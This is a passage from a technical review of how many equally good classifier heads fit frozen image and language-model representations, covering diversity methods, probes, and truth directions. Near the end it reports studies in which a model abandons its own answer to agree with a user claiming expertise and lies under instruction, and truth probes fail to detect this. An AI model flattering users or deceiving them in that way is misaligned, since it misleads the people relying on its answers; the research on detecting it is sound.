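Benoit and colleagues also tested ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in 65 categories with no planted rival concept. For each method on each dataset, the best network beat the second best by 10 to 21 percentage points. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, DivDis had a worst-combination accuracy of 70.5% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled images and 49.4% with the runner-up, a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels. With a vision transformer pretrained on the same labelled images as the first network, it got 22.7%, although that transformer was the best of the ten on Office-Home. Choosing the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy would not have helped either, since it did far worse than the best one on both datasets.

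(The 70.5% is well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis. Benoit and colleagues used another version of the dataset and turned off DivDis's random alterations of the training images, and either change could account for the difference.)

The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled images for one fixed training set and ran D-BAT with each. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the other, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. D-BAT's second model has to differ from its first, so its success depends on which wrong concept the first model learns, and that varies with the architecture.

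Adding more heads did not close the gap. With the second-best networks, accuracy was roughly the same with five heads as with two, and DivDis got worse with 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs makes it hard to optimise. They conclude that extra heads have no practical benefit, but this seems too broad, because Waterbirds has only two planted concepts and a third head has no other planted concept to learn. On the collages, which have four, Lee and colleagues found that going from two DivDis heads to four raised accuracy on the house number from 66.5% to 75.1% and on the garment from 62.5% to 66.1%. Accuracy on the vehicle stayed close to chance, at 53.4%.

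ACE does not address the choice of network. Daniels and colleagues used one pretrained image network, one pretrained language model and two heads in all their main comparisons. Adding heads would create a problem specific to ACE, which requires a quota for every combination of answers in which the heads do not all agree. There are two such combinations with two heads, 14 with four and 1,022 with ten.

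All of these tests with pretrained networks provide only limited evidence about frozen features. DivDis trains the shared network together with the heads, and D-BAT trains a separate network for each model. Daniels and colleagues and Benoit and colleagues appear to have updated the pretrained weights during training. When the features can change, the penalty can reshape them to separate the concepts. Success or failure in these tests therefore does not show whether the original feature vector held both concepts in a form that a linear head could use.

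The gradient penalty requires frozen features. Teney and colleagues point out that a trainable shared network could copy one feature into several channels and give each head its own copy. The heads' gradients with respect to those channels would then be perpendicular even though every head used the same feature. Their frozen collages and an experiment with linear heads on hospital images avoid this problem.

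Freezing the features would also simplify ACE, which alternates between ranking the inputs and training each head on fixed labels, some real and some assigned. With linear heads on frozen features, each training step would be a convex problem. The whole procedure would still not be convex, because the assigned labels depend on the heads' initial weights.

### Diverse heads that all miss the concept

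Benoit and colleagues prove that training many heads to disagree does not guarantee that one of them will learn the right concept. For $m$ target inputs, they show that there can be $2m - 1$ labellings such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs, yet none is right on more than half.

Four inputs are enough to show this. In this example, their true labels are all positive, written + + + +. The example uses seven labellings: + + − −, + − + −, + − − +, the same three with every sign flipped, and − − − −. Any two of the seven agree on either two inputs or none. Six are correct on exactly two inputs, and − − − − is wrong on all four.

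The general proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The $m$ rows, together with the same rows with every sign reversed, give $2m$ labellings. Flipping the signs in every column where one labelling differs from the true labelling makes the two equal, and any two labellings still agree as often as before because each flip changes all of them. The other $2m - 1$ labellings each agree with the true one on half of the inputs or on none. Benoit and colleagues state the result for every $m$, which is slightly too strong, because Hadamard matrices do not exist for every size. With three inputs, for instance, at most four labellings can differ from one another on two or more inputs. The matrices do exist whenever $m$ is a power of two, which is enough for the argument.

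One of the $2m - 1$ labellings is the exact reverse of the truth, so a few target labels would be enough to show that swapping its answers gives a perfect classifier. The others have chance accuracy, so no method of choosing among them would help.

The proposition assumes models flexible enough to produce any labelling. By Cover's count, linear heads meet this assumption when the features have enough dimensions. For example, with 1,000 coordinates, and with 20 labelled source examples and 512 target inputs in general position, there are 1,023 linear heads that fit the source labels, differ from one another on at least half of the target inputs and do no better than chance on those inputs.

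A cap on the length of the weight vector rules out such heads only if the features allow a shorter vector to fit the true concept. If the feature vectors of all 532 inputs had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another, every labelling, including the true one, would need a weight vector of the same length, about 23, to produce scores of 1 and −1. Real features are far from this extreme because similar inputs have similar vectors, which is how a good pretrained network helps.

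Benoit and colleagues took the labels that each trained model gave to a set of images, trained two new networks on part of them from different starting weights, and measured how often the two networks agreed on the rest. Random labels for Waterbirds gave 55% agreement. Labels from D-BAT and DivDis models gave about 90%, slightly more than the true labels did, so these models had learned regular patterns that networks pick up easily. When the models had no pretraining, though, their worst-combination accuracy was below 30%, which shows that a head can learn such a pattern even when it is not the one the labeller meant.

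ACE also favours some heads over others, because training them to be confident about the inputs it selects tends to move their boundaries into regions that contain few inputs. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie in such regions too, which would make ACE's heads more likely to match those concepts. They acknowledge that this is not always enough, and that heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the source labels. If the unlabelled set included enough drawings of robots, half facing left and half facing right, two face-readers could fill ACE's quotas by using the direction each robot faces to give opposite answers about it. They would agree on every photograph of a person, and ACE's loss would be as low as for the face-reader and the word-reader.

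## What is found on frozen image representations

With ordinary images, nobody knows in advance which concepts could each predict the same labels. Researchers can still fit several heads to one frozen network and compare them on images unlike those used for training. On one medical dataset, heads trained in the usual way performed almost identically, although a much better head was possible on the same frozen features.

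### Tumour images from a new hospital

The Camelyon17 dataset contains microscope images of tissue, which a classifier has to label as tumour or normal. The training, validation and test images come from different hospitals. The dataset's creators trained the image network DenseNet-121 with ten random seeds, and its accuracy on images from unfamiliar hospitals varied widely between runs. Teney and colleagues froze one of the ten networks and trained linear heads on its 1,024-dimensional last-layer features.

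Heads trained in the ordinary way scored 68.4% at the test hospital and varied by only about 0.1 points across six seeds. The researchers then trained 12 heads at once with their gradient penalty, which pushes the weight vectors of linear heads to be perpendicular. The version of the penalty that worked best compares only the parts of these vectors along the main directions in which the features vary.

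| Training | Accuracy of the best head (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4 |
| Perpendicular weights | 74.6 |
| Perpendicular along the main directions | 81.6 |
| The same, after fine-tuning and merging the best heads | 82.5 |

The constrained heads score both below and above 68.4%. Teney and colleagues report more variation among heads on this one frozen network than among the ten complete networks.

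The best head was picked using the test hospital's labels. Accuracy on images from the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy at the new ones, so it could not have guided this choice. Labels from another unfamiliar hospital would not have been reliable either, because the best head for the validation hospital was typically not the best for the test hospital. A small set of labels from the test hospital would have been enough. Accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the test set. This is unsurprising, since a random sample of 900 images estimates an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the best head was 13 points ahead of the ordinary head.

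A plausible explanation for the spread is that images from the training hospitals vary very little in some directions, which leaves the loss nearly flat there, while images from the new hospital vary more in those directions. In the ellipsoid formula, $x^\top H^{-1}x$ would then be small for images from the training hospitals and large for images from the new one. A shortage of labels does not explain the spread, because the training settings imply about 300,000 labelled images, so few directions in the 1,024-dimensional space are likely to be completely unconstrained by the data.

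Nobody has shown that the best head recognises tumours while the ordinary one relies on, say, how a hospital prepares slides. The 12 heads also may not all belong to a narrow Rashomon set, because training balanced the classification loss against the penalty but set no limit on the loss.

The method gained much less on questions about photographs, where Teney and colleagues trained small networks on frozen image features. The best of three constrained models answered 51.0% of questions correctly, compared with 49.7% for ordinary training. On questions with rare answers it scored slightly lower, 35.2% against 35.6%. The constrained models often relied on different objects in a picture and still gave the same answer.

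### Probes trained on false positives

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked more directly at what a head learns. Their 148 object probes, all perfect on their training images, had an average accuracy of 81% on new ones. For each object, they also trained a second probe without showing it a single example of the object. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
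2. Run it on more images without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as containing a horse.
3. Train a new probe to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

The second kind of probe averaged 74% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so these probes had about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing. The two weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

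Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a probe can score well while relying entirely on spurious correlations. They define spurious features broadly, as any that help to predict the object but are not causally necessary for it. A horse probe may score a cow highly because of the field it stands in, but also because of its legs and coat, and a probe trained on such cows would learn something about what horses look like. The procedure also creates some of the similarity, because it selects images that the first probe scored highly. The second probe therefore learns to detect whatever the first one responded to, including any features that do belong to horses. Repeating the procedure with a first probe trained on random labels would show how much similarity comes from the selection alone.

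The false-positive probes are poor examples of rival members of a Rashomon set. A probe seven points less accurate on new images would be outside any tight set defined by accuracy on such images. The gap is probably larger on the original training images. The false-positive probe was not trained on the 50 horse images, so if it recognises about 74% of them, it misclassifies 13 of the 100 training images, while the ordinary probe misclassifies none.

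Some related heads do belong to the set. The false-positive probe's weight vector has a part that is perpendicular to all 100 training vectors. Adding any multiple of this part to the ordinary probe leaves the scores of the training images unchanged, so the new head fits them just as well. As the multiple grows, the added part increasingly determines the answers on new images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not test such heads, so it is unclear whether they would still detect horses, or fields, or nothing recognisable.

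The researchers got better evidence that the probes depend on context by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes. The table shows results for ordinary probes and for probes trained with object outlines to respond to the right part of the image.

| Probe | Normal images (%) | Random backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8 | 57.1 |
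| Trained with outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Trained with outlines, same weights at every position | 72.8 | 60.7 |

The probes trained with outlines lost much less accuracy on the pasted images than the ordinary probes did, which suggests that the ordinary probes had depended heavily on the background. Pasted images also look odd, so novelty could account for part of the drop. Visualisations support the background explanation, since the car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and probes for buildings often gave weight to the upper corners of the image, where the sky usually is.

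The researchers call the space of separating probes "enormous". Using the same weights at every position makes a feature count equally wherever it appears. This shrinks the space considerably, and the remaining probes can still separate the training images, but accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only about two points. Such a restriction helps only if it removes a larger share of the unwanted probes than of the wanted ones, and background features can also appear at any position.

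### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that fails on unusual images may do so because of its features or only because of its head. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these cases by training a network in the ordinary way, freezing it, and replacing its head with one fitted by logistic regression. They fitted the new head on a smaller set of images in which every combination of label and rival feature was equally common. The rival features were again the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA.

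| Dataset and head | Worst combination (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original head | 74.9 | 98.1 |
| Waterbirds, new head | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| CelebA, original head | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| CelebA, new head | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Both heads used the same features, so those features must already have held most of the information needed to recognise the bird or the hair colour. Someone still had to identify the rival feature and label it in the balanced set.

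The averages weight each combination by its frequency in the training data, so they estimate accuracy on images distributed like that data. The new head is about four points less accurate on both datasets, so a Rashomon set with a tolerance of one percentage point would exclude it, and one with a tolerance of five would include it. In the original Waterbirds data, the background usually matches the bird, so a head that ignores the background gives up useful information. The head that uses the background is therefore slightly more accurate on the original labels, whereas the labels of the HAPPY/SAD photographs give neither reader an advantage.

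Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. (Lee and colleagues got 7.0% in a similar test with a differently constructed dataset.) When Kirichenko's team replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the network got 94% without retraining. Its score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the toy head with weights on both expression and lettering.

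The features do not always hold enough information about the intended concept. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise in its bottom half. A network trained from scratch on images where the halves always matched used only the top digit and got 0% on the worst combination. A new head recovered the bottom half well when it showed another digit or a garment, but less well when it showed a car or a truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They fitted heads to features selected from all layers, which significantly improved accuracy on the worst group in several benchmarks.

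Image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and retraining only the last layer changes this a little. A standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%, so the new classifier would belong to the Rashomon set only if the tolerance for lost accuracy were very wide.

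### How few target labels are enough

A balanced set is expensive, and a handful of target labels cannot determine a head with a thousand weights. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, reduce the number of weights first. They use the source labels to find a few directions in the frozen representation that each help to predict the label, with every direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. They then describe each target image only by its position along these $d$ directions and fit a head to the target labels. With $M$ target labels, they show that the extra error compared with the best possible head is at most on the order of

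$$|(I - \Pi_d)\,w_T^{*}| + \sqrt{\frac{d}{M}},$$

leaving out a term that does not depend on $d$. Here $w_T^{*}$ is the best head for the target data and $\Pi_d$ projects onto the chosen directions. The first term is the length of the part of the best head that the directions miss, and it shrinks as $d$ grows. The second term grows with $d$, because more weights require more labels. One direction was often best when the target data resembled the source data. Data made up entirely of mismatched birds and backgrounds required more.

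The main experiments used CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. Living17 contains photographs of 17 kinds of animal, and its target images show different subtypes from the training images. With one target label per class, a head on selected directions reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a head on all the features. With five labels per class, the two heads reached 99.2% and 98.8%, and a head on randomly chosen directions also reached 99.2%. On satellite images of Africa with 62 types of land use, five labels per class gave 37.2% with selected directions and 35.1% with all the features. In these experiments, the number of labels needed depended much more on the task than on the method.

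These counts understate the number of labels needed in practice. Chen and colleagues used further labelled target images to tune the number of directions, the learning rate and the penalty, and to decide when to stop training. Labels were also unusually informative in some of the target sets. In the hardest Waterbirds test, every target image had a mismatched background, so every label helped to separate the bird from the background.

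The method can also fail when the correlation in the source data is complete. In the toy representation, the first direction is the sum of expression and lettering. Every direction perpendicular to it gives all the labelled photographs a score of zero, so the source labels give no basis for choosing "expression minus lettering" over "robot" as the second direction. If the method picked "robot", no head built from the two directions could rely on expression alone, however many target labels it had. On the real Waterbirds features, which vary in many more ways, a small number of directions captured both the bird and the background.

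### Agreement among heads on CLIP features

Without any target labels, one might hope to judge heads by how often they agree. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests a version of this idea on linear heads with frozen CLIP features. It relies on a pattern that holds for many datasets. Write $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100. Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data then often fall on a straight line across classifiers:

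$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b.$$

In favourable cases, the rate at which pairs of classifiers agree follows a line with the same $a$ and $b$. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can estimate the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, for instance, a head with 90% accuracy on familiar data should have about 78% accuracy on the new data.

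On CLIP features, the two lines matched only when the heads started from different random weights. When the runs differed only in the order of the training examples or in which 10% of them they used, the heads agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data, and the predicted accuracy was far too high. On artificially corrupted photographs, the average relative error of the predicted accuracy was 14.6% with random starting weights, 37.0% with reordered data and 35.9% with random subsets.

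Raw agreement is a much worse guide to accuracy than the fitted line, because heads on one representation can agree far more often than they are right. On satellite images, treating the agreement rate as the accuracy gave an average relative error of 141%, compared with 7.3% for one method based on the line.

The dependence on starting weights is odd, since penalised linear heads should all converge to the same weights. The experiment deliberately included heads trained for different numbers of passes through the data, so many probably kept part of their random starting weights. Many were probably also too inaccurate to belong to a narrow Rashomon set. Their disagreement therefore doesn't measure the set's size, and the paper offers no theory of why it should match the fall in accuracy.

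The method did not work on Camelyon17, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. That failure can be detected without target labels, but a complete spurious correlation could cause one that can't. If the network encoded lettering so strongly that every trained head classified photographs by the words in them, the heads would agree on every photograph. The method would then predict near-perfect accuracy, even if the words in every target photograph didn't match its content and every answer was wrong.

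### Whether a better representation shrinks the set

The geometry suggests that a better network could leave either more or fewer plausible heads. A Rashomon set can be small because the network makes the intended concept easy to fit, or because it has discarded the intended feature. In the second case, a richer network that also keeps the intended feature makes the set larger and more useful. Donnelly and colleagues saw something similar when adding prototypes to a frozen layer made new acceptable classifiers possible.

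The ten Camelyon17 networks have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seeds. With ordinary heads, their accuracy at the test hospital ranged from 60.2% to 78.5%. Teney and colleagues' full method raised the best accuracy on one network from 60.4% to 75.5%, but on another only from 60.2% to 63.7%. The smallest gain was 0.9 points, on a network whose ordinary head was already among the best. Two networks that perform about equally poorly with ordinary heads can therefore have very different alternative heads available, and searching on only one of them would give a misleading picture of what the labels permit.

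Chen and colleagues compared five pretrained networks, from a small ResNet-18 to a large version of CLIP, and found that their method reached higher accuracy with better networks. This shows that a good head was easier to find with a few target labels, but not that fewer heads fitted the source labels. Benoit and colleagues' comparison of pretrained networks has the same limitation because it measured the heads' accuracy, not the range of answers near-optimal heads could give.

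Good networks also differ in which images they represent as similar. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared CLIP with DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, and with a network trained on labelled images. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours in each representation and measured how many the networks had in common. The overlap varied from image to image, and a small network given only one of the three representations could predict it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.75.

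This matters because a head needs a long weight vector to separate close neighbours. If a photograph has different neighbours in two networks, a limit on that vector's length will tend to restrict the photograph's possible labels differently in each. But Ma and colleagues did not fit competing heads to the same labels, so their results do not show which network allows more possible labels.

Answering that question would require computing the range of near-optimal scores on each network with the same labelled images, target images and tolerance. None of these comparisons did so. The features would also need a common scale, because the same penalty on weights restricts heads less when the feature vectors have larger norms. It is a little surprising that no such comparison was made, since the computation takes little compute for linear heads.

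### Shared features and shared mistakes

Systems built on the same network often fail on the same cases, which seems odd if many heads on one representation can disagree. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, both would fail 1% if failures were independent. If both actually fail 3%, the ratio is 3.

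In the paper's image experiment, one model predicted whether a celebrity was wearing earrings and another whether they were wearing a necklace. The ratio was highest when both models were networks trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. It was lower for two linear heads on frozen CLIP features, and lowest when both were fine-tuned versions of CLIP. The paper had predicted that the networks trained from scratch would share the fewest failures. It suggests that these networks learned quirks of the dataset that CLIP's much broader training discouraged.

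*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the hypothesis that shared components lead to shared failures. The image results support it only partly, because heads on frozen features shared more failures than fine-tuned networks, but networks with no pretrained component in common shared the most. The two models in each pair also had different tasks, so the ratio provides little evidence about heads fitted to the same labels.

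Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, did fit heads to the same labels. Their task was to outline structures in medical images, such as polyps, brain tumours and parts of the eye. They trained linear heads on frozen networks with four random seeds each and scored every test image by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. They then calculated how strongly two heads' scores were correlated across images. In a comparison of 17 networks on five tasks, the average correlations were:

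| Pair of heads | Average correlation, by task |
|---|---|
| Same frozen network, different seeds | 0.959–0.989 |
| Different networks of the same family | 0.400–0.745 |
| Networks of different families | 0.194–0.650 |

Choi and colleagues convert the correlation between failures into an effective number of models. For $M$ models whose failures have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}.$$

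When the researchers counted roughly the worst third of all scores as failures, four heads on four different networks were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent models on average, depending on the task. By the same formula, four heads with a failure correlation of 0.9 would be equivalent to about 1.1. More complex heads and fine-tuning narrowed the gap in failure correlation between pairs of heads that shared a network and pairs that did not, but sometimes increased the correlation between heads on different networks.

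The Rashomon set can be large even when the correlation between seeds is near-perfect, because different seeds should lead to nearly the same linear head, as they did on Camelyon17. Every ordinary run there made almost the same number of errors, but a search for different heads on the same features found one that cut the error rate at the test hospital by about two fifths. The remaining errors may occur because the frozen features lack the necessary information or because the search missed better heads. A similar search on the medical outlines would show how many of the shared failures another head could avoid.

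## What is found on language-model activations

On frozen image features, ordinary training revealed little about how different the other good heads could be. This is easier to examine in language models, because anyone can write sentences whose labels differ under two candidate concepts. For example, adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value and changes little else.

A language model represents each token of a text (a word or part of one) as a vector, which every layer updates. To build a probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts, such as statements labelled true or false, or reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. They save vectors from one layer, usually the last token's vector or an average over several tokens, and fit a linear head to them. The vectors have 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B.

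There are often fewer labelled texts than activation coordinates. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 examples, so any heads that fit the examples exactly form a set with at least 1,985 dimensions. The paper warns that a probe's accuracy can then be robust while its direction is mostly noise. It therefore refits each probe to 200 random resamples of the data and calls the direction stable if the refitted directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. But, as with retraining from different seeds, a stable direction does not rule out other heads that fit just as well.

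The fitting method can affect a probe's direction more than the choice of training sample does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. The least similar pair of the five weight vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84. The difference between the average vectors of the two classes, which people also use as a probe, was more stable, at 0.99. But the trained weight vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.3 with that difference, because a trained probe also puts weight on coordinates that only help to cancel noise.

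Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions between these two extremes. Write $\Delta\mu$ for the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ for the covariance within the classes. The family is

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and a smaller one gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the head normally gives all training examples of a class the same score as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and so separates the classes perfectly.

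That perfect fit poorly predicts performance on new texts, where a moderate $\lambda$ did best. The tests covered truth and sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little under halfway through each model. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best directions reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89, which would put it outside any narrow Rashomon set defined by accuracy on new texts.

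Detection and steering (adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does) worked best with different directions. For truth, adding the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as adding the mean difference did, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had a 27–56% stronger effect than the mean difference. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering. In all three models and for both concepts, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detection direction was, so choosing a classifier by its effect on the model's answers would tend to select a worse detector.

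### Truth probes that follow another concept

A sentence like "sixty is larger than fifty" is true exactly when the first number is larger. A classifier that detects truth and one that detects whether the first number is larger would both label every such sentence correctly, but they would disagree on every "smaller than" sentence. Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on such sentences in 2023, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with a baseline that uses only the wording. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", was right 7% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so the probe had mostly learned the numbers' relative size. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version was right 55% of the time, and the baseline was never right.

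Probes trained on both kinds of sentence were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation in both models, compared with 49% for the baseline. They presumably also classified the "larger than" sentences about as well as the original probes did. If so, this is real multiplicity, because probes on the same activations fit the same labels but give opposite answers elsewhere. The labelled "smaller than" sentences served the same purpose as a labelled photograph of a smiling face with SAD written on it.

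The concept a probe tracks can also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes classified new statements of this kind almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would give the same results. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds of statement.

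Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses for negated statements, and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction held about 38% and the other about 10%. At layer 12 both held about 33%, and in later layers the non-reversing direction held more. A classifier that tracks truth regardless of negation may therefore be hardly available in the early layers, much as an image network can discard a feature. Around layer 12, classifiers based on either direction are available at similar strength, and labels on affirmative statements give no reason to prefer one over the other.

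Probes for properties other than truth can have the same problem. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe at layer 32 of a model distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the format of the tasks explained all the separation. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on other collections of texts, apparently because they had relied on the language and topic of each text.

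A common check does not detect such cases. Researchers retrain the probe on shuffled labels and confirm that its accuracy on new examples falls to chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task was 69–91% with the real labels and 33% with shuffled ones. This shows that the real labels match some regularity in the activations, but a probe that responds to size would pass the check as easily as one that responds to truth.

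### Similar weights and similar answers

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven question sets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics. At the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 3,584 coordinates, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The probes for two general-knowledge sets had a cosine above 0.7 and worked on each other's questions, but those for biology and mathematics transferred poorly. The researchers conclude that the model's geometries of truth are "irreconcilable".

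A low cosine is weak evidence for this. In the toy representation, two perpendicular heads gave identical scores to every photograph and differed only on robots. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Most truth probes trained on different kinds of statement had cosines near zero with each other, yet a probe trained on definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides", had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The activations varied mainly along fewer than 200 of their 8,192 dimensions, so weights in the other dimensions had almost no effect on the scores.

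Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, so it compares the probes' outputs instead of their weights. In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested how well each cosine between a probe and a reference probe trained on another dataset predicts the first probe's AUROC on that dataset. The table gives the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit explains.

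| Model and type of label | Weighted cosine | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The close fit between the weighted cosine and AUROC is partly a mathematical necessity. The follow-up proves that when classes are balanced and scores are normally distributed, both depend on the same signal-to-noise ratio in nearly the same way. The reference probe also requires labels from the new dataset, so the weighted cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

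Azizian and colleagues' finding that probes fail to transfer between datasets does not depend on cosines, so it still holds. A mathematics probe's failure on biology would show multiplicity only if a second probe fit the mathematics labels equally well and answered the biology questions differently. Their experiments come close to providing one. A probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse on each than the probe trained on that dataset alone. If the tolerance covers this difference on mathematics, the joint probe and the mathematics probe both belong to the Rashomon set for the mathematics labels, but only the joint probe is reliable on biology.

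However, the joint probe need not follow a single concept of truth. Adding up the seven separately trained weight vectors worked about as well as the joint probe, which may therefore amount to seven specialised probes in one vector, each with little effect on the ranking of answers in the other tasks.

Ying and colleagues give a clearer case of rival concepts. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), using about 1,200 statements of each kind except ethical, which had 4,000. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind, and most did well on the others. On two kinds of lying, however, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, little better than chance. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model had instructions to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted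 as lies because they went against what the user expected.

One probe trained on all of these data did well on every set. To do well on the second kind of lying, a probe must score false statements as more honest than true ones, so this probe cannot be a detector of literal truth. For ordinary facts, "the statement is true" and "the statement is what the user expects" give the same labels. Under the pretend-dishonest prompt the labels differ, and the ordinary probes, which scored 0.55 there, matched neither set consistently.

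The model's training affects this too. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on the first kind of lying in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat-trained versions, it was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

### Removing a direction and training again

Another way to explore the set is to remove the best direction and see whether a new probe can still predict the label. Iterative null-space projection does this repeatedly:

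1. Train a linear probe with weight vector $w$.
2. Subtract from every activation vector its component along $w$, so that this probe no longer works.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors, and continue until no probe beats guessing.

The directions are all perpendicular to one another, and the number of rounds looks like a count of usable directions. Ying and colleagues used the method in stages, first training on all domains together and extracting five directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading, and the other four also worked across the domains. They then removed nine more directions that only some of the domains shared. Training on one domain at a time, they found four further directions for each, which were accurate in that domain and close to chance in the others.

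The five general directions predict the same label in every domain tested. This looks like redundancy, where the model stores one concept in several places and heads that use different copies largely agree. The specialised directions predict the label in one domain and carry almost no information about it elsewhere. They are evidence of real multiplicity to the extent that they fit their own domain as well as the best probe does.

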